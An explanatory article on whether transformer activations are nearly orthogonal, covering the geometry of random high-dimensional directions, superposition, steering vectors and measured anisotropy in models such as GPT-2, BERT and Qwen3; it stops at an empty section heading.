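# Are transformer activations nearly orthogonal? What the answer means for superposition and for steering with added directions

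## What does it mean to call activations nearly orthogonal?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Two vectors are orthogonal when the angle between them is 90 degrees, and nearly orthogonal when the angle is close to that. Almost all pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal in a space of several thousand dimensions, though few are in a plane. People who explain language models use this fact to explain how a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, and why one can add a vector to its internal state without disturbing much else. Whether the fact supports either explanation depends a good deal on which vectors are involved.

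### The residual stream and its directions

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of a transformer's internal state. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, which is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each token separately. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the token embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. A matrix called the unembedding turns the stream's final value into a score for every possible next token.

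An activation, or hidden state, is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token. It has d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Nothing in the architecture singles out any one of these numbers. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This is why researchers look for meaning in directions instead of single coordinates.

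The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product, ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d y_d, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. "Nearly orthogonal" means a cosine close to 0, but the term is imprecise unless it comes with a threshold. Angles between 85 and 95 degrees have cosines within about 0.087 of zero. Narrowing the range to between 89 and 91 degrees lowers that bound to about 0.017, which is much harder for many vectors to meet at once.

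The network also uses inner products to detect what an activation represents. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, work through an invented case with the dimensions of GPT-3, where d is 12,288. Suppose one direction M stands for the first name Michael, another direction J for the last name Jordan, and a third for basketball, all three nearly perpendicular. A neuron in an MLP takes the inner product of the activation with M + J. The result is 2 if both names are present and at most 1 otherwise. The neuron then subtracts 1 and replaces anything negative with zero, so it outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Phelps. The layer multiplies the basketball direction by this output and adds the result to the stream. Sanderson and Sun point out that real neurons are rarely this tidy, but the network does perform these operations.

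### Features, superposition and steering

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is about weddings" or "is a question". According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode features as directions in activation space, and one can also use directions to read them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give several reasons to expect this. A neuron that matches a template produces a linear code automatically, since it fires more strongly the better the match. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly coded feature in a single step, while non-linear codes are possible but take several layers to unpack. Separate directions may also help a network generalise to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

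Writing a feature and reading it are different operations, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each its own vector. If the input has features with strengths z₁, …, z_m, the activation is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m,

where aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, the direction along which the model writes it. To read feature i, one takes the inner product of x with a probe vector bᵢ. Putting the sum into this inner product gives

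read-out of i = z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + z₂⟨bᵢ, a₂⟩ + … + z_m⟨bᵢ, a_m⟩.

The term for feature i itself should equal zᵢ. All the other terms are interference, which is a change in the read-out of one feature caused by the presence of another. So the inner product between one feature's probe vector and another feature's representation vector has to be small.

The angle between two representation vectors is a separate matter. Take a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6 and are far from perpendicular. The probes b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25) nevertheless recover both features exactly, because ⟨b_cat, a_happy⟩ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and ⟨b_happy, a_cat⟩ = 0. There is a further reason to keep the two apart. With word embeddings, as Elhage and colleagues note in the superposition paper, one could apply a random linear transformation and undo it in the weights that follow,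 and the model would be the same. The cosines between representation vectors would change, while every product ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ would stay as it was. (Most transformers rescale the activation before each layer reads it, which restricts this freedom in the residual stream.)

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another. Superposition is the representation of more than d features by directions that overlap slightly, which causes some interference. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which demonstrates the effect in very small networks, argues that this interference is tolerable because features are sparse. Any given text has only a few of the possible features, so few can interfere at once.

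Researchers often look for a model's features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and its decoder holds the directions that rebuild the activation. The two sets of weights can differ, which has led to some confusion about which of them holds a feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues argue that a feature has two directions, and that the encoder weights serve as probe vectors and the decoder weights as representation vectors.

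A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The activation x becomes x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used way to compute v, which is to take the average activation over prompts that express the target concept and subtract the average over prompts that do not. The method in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

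Adding αv at a layer changes that layer's read-out along a probe b by exactly α⟨b, v⟩. Spillover is a change in a property that the vector was not meant to affect. Projection removal subtracts an activation x's component along a chosen unit vector u, leaving x − ⟨u, x⟩u, which is orthogonal to u.

### Four kinds of vector

Statements about near-orthogonality in language models concern at least four different objects, and writers often slide from one to another without saying so.

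The broadest claims are about whole activations on different inputs. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) argues that almost all pairs of representations become "semantically independent by default" because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost certainly perpendicular. If this is literally true, the activations for two unrelated sentences should have a cosine near zero, which is easy to check on any model whose activations we can inspect.

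Token embedding and unembedding vectors are fixed rows or columns of the model's weight matrices, so they don't change with the surrounding text. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the embeddings and unembeddings of large models and found most of the variation in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. The dimension of the space is therefore a poor guide to how much of it these vectors use. Orthogonality would also sometimes make predictions worse. In a transformer with no layers, the score for "Obama" after "Barack" is the inner product of the embedding of "Barack" and the unembedding of "Obama", which has to be large for the model to predict "Obama". The same direct path contributes one term to the score in every deeper transformer.

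Near-orthogonality is most useful for explaining superposition, which concerns feature directions. A feature direction is one component of an activation, and researchers have to infer it with a sparse autoencoder or a trained probe before they can measure any angle. Each feature has a representation vector and a probe vector, so "features are nearly orthogonal" can refer to angles among the representation vectors, among the probe vectors, or between the two sets.

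Researchers build steering vectors from whole activations on two sets of prompts. Besides the intended concept, a vector includes any other difference between the sets, such as length, tone or vocabulary, so it may not match a single feature direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) holds that the steering vectors of unrelated concepts are probably nearly orthogonal, so steering along one should have little effect on the other. It also offers a transformation for attributes whose vectors are nearly parallel, where steering along one also moves the activation along the other.

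Nearly orthogonal steering vectors can serve the same purpose, so a small cosine between two vectors does not show that they do different things. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually constructed steering vectors with vectors that a trained network predicts, both used to make a model write in a given author's style. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, the average cosine between the manual and the predicted vector was −0.03, −0.05 and −0.04 at the three layers tested, yet the two methods reached comparable accuracy on style.

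### Perpendicular features inside similar activations

A small calculation shows how far feature directions and whole activations can come apart. Let c, w, q, h and p be five unit vectors, all exactly perpendicular to one another. The vector c stands for something present in every input, w for "is about weddings", q for "is a question", h for "is about horses" and p for "is in the past tense". A question about weddings and a past-tense sentence about horses might give the activations

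x = 6c + 2w + 3q
y = 6c + 2h + 3p.

Only the common feature contributes to the inner product, which is 6 × 6 = 36. Each activation has length √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, so the cosine is 36/49, or about 0.73, an angle of roughly 43 degrees. The feature directions are exactly orthogonal, but the two activations, which share only the common feature, are much closer to parallel than random vectors would be. The inner product with w still gives the correct read-outs, 2 for x and 0 for y. Subtracting 6c from both activations reduces their cosine to zero.

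More generally, suppose two activations share a part of length m, and their remaining parts each have length s and are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. Their cosine is then m²/(m² + s²), which is 0.9 when m is three times s.

Activations can also be perpendicular when the representation vectors that make them up are not. The cat and happy vectors from before have a cosine of 0.6, but if features may take negative values, the activations a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy − 0.6a_cat = (0, 0.8) are exactly perpendicular.

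Activations tend to favour some directions, so that randomly chosen pairs have a cosine well above zero. This is called anisotropy, and a shared component like 6c is one source. What remains after subtracting the average activation may still be spread very unevenly over the d dimensions. The effective dimension measures this as the number of equally used dimensions that would give the same typical cosine. For centred vectors with covariance matrix Σ, it is (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Ten uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance have an effective dimension of 10. If one has variance 9 and the other nine have variance 1, the effective dimension falls to 18²/90 = 3.6.

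### The popular argument, step by step

The familiar argument uses a fact about geometry to draw a conclusion about what happens inside a model. Few authors state all of it. Most of the part about storage comes from Sanderson and Sun, and the conclusion about added vectors comes from the paper on multi-attribute steering. The full argument goes as follows.

1. Two directions drawn at random in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost certainly nearly perpendicular. This is a matter of probability, and one can prove it without looking at any model.

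2. The directions that a trained model uses behave like random ones. Here the claim is about the outcome of training, so it calls for measurement, and the answer may differ for activations, token vectors, feature directions and steering vectors. *Epistemology of Generative AI* passes over this step when it concludes that concepts stay apart without any need for learning.

3. A model can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions. Sanderson and Sun rest this on the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space, which grows exponentially with the dimension. But that number says how many directions fit. How many features the model can use depends also on how many are present at once and on how later layers read them.

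4. A vector added for one feature therefore leaves the other features alone. At the layer of the addition, the change in another read-out is α⟨b, v⟩, which can be large in spite of a small cosine if α is large. What the remaining layers do with the altered activation is a question about the rest of the network, and no angle at a single layer settles it.

Each step is a separate claim and needs its own test. For instance, the proof of the first step would still hold even if all the feature directions in GPT-3 were parallel.

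## How close to perpendicular are random directions in high dimensions?

The first step of the popular argument is a theorem with a short proof. A random direction is a unit vector that is equally likely to point anywhere in d-dimensional space. The cosine between two independent random directions, x and y, is their inner product, which stays the same if both are rotated together. So we can rotate them until x is (1, 0, …, 0), as Smith, Ortmann and colleagues (2023) do in *On the distribution of cosine similarity with application to biology*. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the rotated y.

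That coordinate is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of y's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same mean, so each has mean 1/d. The cosine therefore has an expected value of 0, a variance of 1/d and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is its typical distance from 0. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) mistakenly gives 1/√d as the cosine's "expected value".

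The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has a density at t proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so all cosines between −1 and 1 are equally likely. In thousands of dimensions the density falls off quickly on both sides of zero and is almost exactly normal, with standard deviation 1/√d. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, found that the angle, suitably rescaled, is very close to normal from five dimensions on. They present their results as a rigorous form of the old folklore that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

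A simple bound on the tails is often more useful than the exact formula:

P(|cos| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2).

To see where it comes from, consider the unit vectors whose inner product with x exceeds ε. They form a cap on the sphere. The cap's share of the sphere's surface equals the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that runs from the centre to the cap. For ε up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a smaller ball, centred at εx, with radius √(1 − ε²). Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the cone's share is at most (1 − ε²)^(d/2), which is at most exp(−dε²/2). A second cap on the opposite side, where the cosine is below −ε, doubles the figure. (The bound holds for larger ε too, by a slightly different argument.)

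Many language models have d = 4,096, which gives the cosine a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. At that size, 99% of random pairs have an angle between about 87.7° and 92.3°, and fewer than three pairs in a billion have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. In 768 dimensions, the size of the smallest GPT-2, about one pair in 180 has a cosine outside that range.

The distribution of cosines between random directions gives researchers a baseline for what counts as a large cosine, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives it for this purpose. In a 4,096-dimensional model, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so two directions with that cosine are almost certainly related in some way. This is true even though the angle between them is 84°, which most people would call nearly orthogonal.

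### From one pair to many

A model that uses thousands or millions of directions has a great many pairs, and some of them will overlap much more than a typical pair does. Suppose you compare one random direction with N others. By the tail estimate, the number of overlaps larger than ε is roughly N exp(−dε²/2). This falls to about 1 when

ε = √(2 ln N / d),

which is therefore roughly the largest overlap that one direction has with any of the others. Among all N directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so the same reasoning gives √(4 ln N / d) for the worst pair in the whole set. Cai and colleagues prove the second formula, with a small correction, for N that does not grow too fast with d. The last two columns below use a million directions.

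| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 99% of angles | Largest overlap of one direction | Largest overlap of any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 84.7° to 95.3° | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 86.3° to 93.7° | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 87.7° to 92.3° | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 88.7° to 91.3° | 0.05 | 0.07 |

N enters only through its logarithm, while d enters directly, so adding dimensions affects overlap far more than adding directions. A synthetic benchmark for sparse autoencoders, published in 2026, has 16,000 feature directions in 768 dimensions. To check whether a real language model, with many more features, would have far more overlap, the benchmark's paper compares this with ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, roughly one for every token in a large model's training data. Each direction's largest overlap with any other averages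 about 0.14 in the benchmark and about 0.08 in the larger set. The comparison assumes that the real model's directions are random, which is the second step of the popular argument.

The logarithm also explains the well-known claim that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A University of Washington lecture, *521 lecture 7*, proves it using vectors whose coordinates are each chosen at random to be +1/√d or −1/√d. These vectors obey the same tail bound. The probability that at least one pair among N of them overlaps by more than ε is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each pair, which is at most N² exp(−dε²/2). This is less than 1 as long as N is below exp(dε²/4), so there must be a set of N vectors in which no pair overlaps by more than ε.

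The lecture's example of "close to 90°" is an angle between 88° and 92°, which corresponds to ε = 0.035. At this tolerance, exp(dε²/4) grows slowly at first. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, it gives a guarantee of only about 42 directions, although the same space has room for 12,288 that are exactly perpendicular. By this argument, random choice gives more directions than a set of perpendicular axes only from around 34,000 dimensions. Widening the tolerance to 5° on either side raises the guarantee for GPT-3 to about 14 billion directions.

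The claim that random directions are nearly perpendicular fails in low dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 random vectors in 30 dimensions, a correlation as high as 0.615 can arise by chance. They also show that the angles depend on how fast the number of vectors, N, grows relative to the dimension, d. If ln N stays negligible compared with d, all the angles approach 90° as d grows. If ln N grows in proportion to d, the smallest angle approaches a value below 90°, and if ln N grows faster still, the smallest angle approaches zero.

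### What careful placement can gain

Training might arrange directions better than chance would. How much better it could do depends on whether we measure the worst pair or the average over all pairs.

The Welch bound sets a floor. For N unit vectors in d dimensions, with N at least d, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, state it as

largest |cos| ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

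The proof uses the N × N matrix of inner products between the vectors. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them can be non-zero, because the vectors are d-dimensional. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when those d are equal, so it is at least N²/d. This sum also equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, N(N − 1), shows that the average squared cosine is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest squared cosine is at least the average, which gives the bound.

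When N is much larger than d, the lowest possible average squared cosine is almost exactly 1/d, which random directions already achieve. With 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, even a perfect arrangement would lower the average by only about 5%, and with ten trillion in 8,192 dimensions the reduction would be negligible. With so many directions, careful placement can only spread nearly the same total overlap more evenly among the pairs.

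Spreading the overlap evenly across pairs reduces the largest overlap, and reduces it a lot when N is only a few times d. Luisto searched for good arrangements by computer, using methods that included treating directions as particles that repel one another. The best set of 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions had a largest overlap of 0.082, compared with about 0.22 from the formula for random directions and a Welch floor of 0.034.

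For very large N, the known gains over random directions are smaller. Suppose you pick directions one at a time and reject any candidate that overlaps by more than ε with one already chosen. Each chosen direction rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere, so you can continue until N is about exp(dε²/2). The worst overlap is then close to √(2 ln N / d), which is lower than for random directions by a factor of √2. For ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions, rejection lowers the worst overlap from about 0.12 to about 0.09.

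The Welch floor for that set is lower still, at 0.011, but no arrangement of that size can reach it because, as Liu and colleagues note, sets that meet the bound exactly can have at most d(d + 1)/2 members, or about 34 million here. The true optimum lies between this floor and the earlier figure. Luisto relates the problem to sphere packing, where exact answers are known for only a handful of dimensions. Simple estimates based on surface area don't help, because in 768 dimensions they would allow about 7 × 10¹¹⁶ exactly perpendicular vectors, when the correct number is 768.

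### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to explain why high-dimensional spaces have room for so many nearly perpendicular directions. The lemma is about compressing data. For any n points in a space of any dimension, and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into k dimensions that keeps every squared distance between the points within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided k is larger than a constant times ln n / ε². Luisto uses the constant 8 and lists several others from the literature.

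The lecture notes *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma* prove the lemma with a random map into k dimensions. If k is a constant times ln(1/δ)/ε², the map preserves the squared length of any fixed vector to within a factor of 1 ± ε, except with probability at most δ. The notes apply this to the difference between each pair of n points, with δ = 1/n². There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that the map distorts any of them by more than this factor is below one half.

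We can get nearly perpendicular directions from the lemma by compressing N exactly perpendicular unit vectors from N dimensions into fewer. Luisto calculated that for 768 dimensions and a cosine of about 1/3, the lemma guarantees about 13 vectors, fewer than the 768 exactly perpendicular ones the space already has. For a cosine of 0.1, the guarantee becomes useful only in tens of thousands of dimensions. The guarantee is weak because the lemma has to work for every possible set of points. The direct argument with random signs yields more than a billion directions for 768 dimensions and a cosine of 1/3.

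The lemma also doesn't establish whether a given set of vectors is nearly orthogonal. Its map approximately preserves distances, so two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 before compression will have a cosine of about 0.9 afterwards. An inner product can be computed from squared lengths and a squared distance, but the error grows with the lengths of the vectors and can be larger than a small inner product. *Node Similarities under Random Projections* (2024) therefore analyses inner products and cosines separately, and finds that random projection estimates cosines much more precisely. Finally, the lemma concerns a map chosen to preserve distances, so it doesn't show whether a trained network's weights act like such a map.

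### Half of a "wedding" vector

Researchers have also used high-dimensional geometry to explain an experiment on a real model. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 coordinates, with a vector that made it write about weddings. They then added only the first part of the vector, setting the remaining coordinates to zero. One team member had given this about a 75% chance of failing, because he expected the shortened vector to point in a completely different direction. For each of six prompts, the team generated 100 completions at every cut-off and counted the wedding words. The count rose fairly smoothly as they included more of the vector. For one prompt, the first 1,120 coordinates produced more wedding words than all 1,600.

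A commenter in the online discussion attributed this to geometry. The commenter wrote that two random vectors in 1,600 dimensions are between 82° and 98° apart 99% of the time, while setting half of a vector's coordinates to zero turns it by only 60°. The shortened wedding vector would therefore still be much closer to the original than the vector for any unrelated concept is.

The commenter worked out both figures mentally and got them wrong, but the correct figures support the point more strongly. The standard deviation of the cosine in 1,600 dimensions is 1/40, so 99% of angles lie within about 3.7° of 90°, not 8°. The inner product of the shortened vector w′ with the original w is the squared length of w′, so the cosine of the angle between them is |w′|/|w|. If the length of w is spread evenly over its coordinates, keeping a fraction f of them gives a cosine of √f. Keeping half gives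 a cosine of 0.71, or an angle of 45°, and keeping the first 70% gives an angle of about 33°.

The smooth rise also has a simple explanation. The read-out of the wedding feature is an inner product, which is a sum over coordinates, so if the coordinates contribute about equally, the first half of the vector supplies about half of the read-out. This requires the vector's length to be spread across many coordinates. If a handful held most of it, the angle would depend on whether the cut removed them. The near-perpendicularity of random directions matters only for the comparison with unrelated concepts. This explanation doesn't account for why, for one prompt, 70% of the vector worked better than all of it.

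### When directions are not uniformly random

Apart from the lemma and the Welch bound, the results so far assume that directions are random in a specific way. *Axis Tour* (2024) lists three conditions that the 1/√d rule requires for vectors with random coordinates: the coordinates must be independent, they must average zero, and no single coordinate may dominate the inner product. Activations come from a trained network, so there is no reason to assume they meet any of these conditions.

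Consider first vectors that average zero but vary more in some directions than in others. Let Σ be their covariance matrix. The inner product of two independent draws has mean zero and variance tr(Σ²), while the squared length of each is about tr Σ. The variance of the cosine is then approximately

tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)²,

which is 1 divided by the effective dimension. So the typical cosine is 1/√(effective dimension), and d itself drops out. Smith and colleagues derive this for vectors in which no single direction carries too much of the variance. They also show that the spread of the cosine is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions, so unequal variance can only make typical overlaps larger.

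For example, if 100 of 4,096 directions have variance 40 and the other 3,996 have variance 1, then tr Σ = 4,000 + 3,996 = 7,996 and tr(Σ²) = 160,000 + 3,996 = 163,996. The effective dimension is 7,996²/163,996, or about 390, so these vectors overlap about as much as random vectors in 390 dimensions, even though they vary in all 4,096. The typical cosine is 0.05, compared with 0.016 when all variances are equal, and the range containing the middle 99% of angles widens from about 2.3° on either side of 90° to about 7.5°.

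A shared mean does more damage. Suppose each vector is a fixed mean μ plus a random part with covariance Σ. The earlier formula for two activations with a shared part then holds on average, with |μ|² for the shared part and tr Σ for the rest. The expected cosine is about

|μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ),

as Smith and colleagues also find. Let each of 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1/3. The offset would be hard to notice in any one coordinate. But |μ|² is 4,096/9, or about 455, and the expected cosine is 455/(455 + 4,096) = 0.1. The spread around this value is still only about 0.016, so 99% of pairs have an angle between roughly 82° and 86.6°, and hardly any are perpendicular. If the mean of each coordinate is 1, the expected cosine is 0.5 and the typical angle is 60°.

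Adding dimensions does not bring such vectors closer to perpendicular. If every new coordinate has the same mean and variance as the old ones, |μ|² and tr Σ grow in proportion, so the expected cosine stays the same and only the spread around it shrinks. Vectors that are typically 84° apart, or 60° apart, would be even more reliably at that angle in a larger space.

Cai and colleagues use angles to test whether a set of vectors has uniformly random directions. The test rejects uniformity if the smallest angle between any two vectors is too small to be chance. In simulations in five dimensions, it rejected in 90.5% of runs when every coordinate was uniform between 0 and 1, which gives the vectors a shared mean. It rejected in 99.45% when the coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, which makes the variance very unequal across directions. It rejected in 4.3% when the directions were uniform.

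Real data can also be transformed to meet the assumptions. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) transforms 300-dimensional word embeddings so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one. Among 10,000 random pairs, 1 divided by the variance of the cosine was 309.7, close to the 300 that the theorem predicts. The rule can therefore hold for vectors learned from language, but only after the transformation has removed the shared mean and equalised the variance. The result gives no information about the angles between the original embeddings.

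## Are the hidden states of real language models nearly orthogonal?

Hidden states are usually not nearly orthogonal. In most transformers that researchers have measured, activations from unrelated texts point in broadly the same direction. In some current models, the average cosine between them is 0.99, an angle of about 8°. Much of this similarity comes from a component that nearly all activations share, so subtracting it can change the angles a great deal.

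The standard measure of anisotropy is the average cosine over randomly chosen pairs of activations from one layer. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses the length of the average activation divided by the average length of an activation. If all activations have the same length, the square of this ratio is almost exactly the average cosine, so a high average cosine is a sign of a shared mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) uses both the cosine and IsoScore, which measures how evenly activations vary across the dimensions. Adding the same vector to every activation changes the average cosine but not IsoScore.

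### Early measurements and a few dominant coordinates

The average-cosine measure goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019). Ethayarajh ran sentences from a set of semantic-similarity tests through BERT and GPT-2, two transformers with 12 layers each, and ELMo, an older recurrent network. At every layer, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine over a random sample of a thousand representations of words that occur in at least five different contexts. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Every layer of all three models was anisotropic except ELMo's input layer, and anisotropy was generally greater in higher layers.

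A cosine therefore means little unless it is compared with the average cosine of random pairs from the same layer. If that average is 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. For this reason, Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity score.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of coordinates produce most of the cosine similarity between hidden states. The cosine of two hidden states u and v is a sum over coordinates, with coordinate i contributing uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|). They calculated each coordinate's share for 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer the average cosine was 0.885, and three coordinates contributed 97% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet a single coordinate contributed more than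 99%. These "rogue dimensions" have average values far from zero. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A large, constant coordinate would push all cosines towards 1 without changing which pairs were more alike. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the rogue dimensions did more than this by deleting them and comparing the new cosines with the old. In layer 11 of BERT, after they deleted just one coordinate, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. So in the later layers, a few coordinates determined both the average cosine and the differences between pairs.

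They also set coordinates to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A cosine near 1 in these models is therefore weak evidence that the model treats two inputs similarly.

### Does attention cause anisotropy?

Earlier work traced anisotropy to rare tokens. During training, the loss pushes the vectors of rare and unused tokens in one direction, and the other representations drift too. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that build their representations from characters or bytes and so should largely avoid the problem. All of them were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes for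 both input and prediction seemed more anisotropic than the rest.

Godey and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers for speech and images, so language itself is not the cause either. Every layer of every speech model had an average cosine of at least 0.2. By contrast, most convolutional networks, which process images without attention, were close to isotropic. Some of these networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean, but ConvNeXt does not and was isotropic too.

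To look for a mechanism, Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block and added one fixed random vector to all its inputs. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. As that vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning that each token drew on fewer others. They then followed a BERT model through training. A token's attention to another depends on the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and the average query and average key drifted along a common line as attention sharpened. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that anisotropy follows from it, but their evidence for that order is a correlation over training. The word "inherent" in their title is too strong, because one of their image transformers, MiT, was isotropic and another, ViT, had a low average cosine in every layer.

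Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, give a counterexample among language models. They found that the large Pythia models are isotropic because training tunes their final layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the unembedding. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.8 for Pythia between the last tokens of different prompts, but this measurement excludes the last layer. Both findings can be right if Pythia's activations share a large component until the final normalisation removes it. Attention would then favour anisotropy inside the network, but the output could still be isotropic.

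More recent work looks for causes in training as a whole. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) estimated, at successive points in training, the few directions along which concepts vary in the activations. They found that the gradient (the signal that updates the weights) concentrated much more on these directions than on control directions. On this account, training strengthens directions that are already dominant.

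### Models of 2025 and 2026

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) made the broadest recent measurements in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They ran 21 models from five families, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3 from 2025, on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. For each layer, they averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. They also counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance around the mean) it takes to account for 98% of the variance. The table gives both figures for six of the models, at the middle layer where the languages overlap most.

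| Model | Dimensions | Average cosine | Components holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

In four of the five families, the average cosine rises quickly in the first layers, stays high through the middle and drops sharply in the last two layers. Holmström and colleagues report values above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model, although XGLM-4.5B dips to 0.57 at one point in the middle. Anisotropy does not seem to make a model worse, since the most anisotropic families, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, also did best when fine-tuned on English and tested in other languages.

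OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99, but their activations vary around the mean in different ways. At this cosine, the shared mean accounts for about 99% of an activation's squared length, so the part that varies is only about a tenth as long as the whole. In OPT, this part spreads over thousands of directions. In Qwen3, almost all of its variance lies along two directions, or possibly one, since the method cannot return a count below two.

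Some models have much lower cosines. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports cosines of about 0.2 (78°) for Llama and Mistral, with little change from layer to layer. Holmström and colleagues did not test these two families, and they sampled tokens from throughout a sentence instead of only the last one, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the models. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) also found that Llama's word representations are anisotropic, with the average cosine rising suddenly at the second layer and then declining.

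For GPT-2 one can check directly that a shared mean is large enough to explain the cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each token type and compares the length m of the overall mean with the typical distance s of a type from it. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, s is about 0.8 times m. The formula for vectors with a shared part, m²/(m² + s²), then gives a cosine of 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61, which is close to the 0.6 that Ethayarajh measured. At the last layer the ratio falls to 0.3 and the formula gives 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, a more recent model, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which corresponds to cosines between 0.67 and 0.74. (Single activations vary more than averages over a token type, so their cosines should be somewhat lower.)

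### Very large activations on a few tokens

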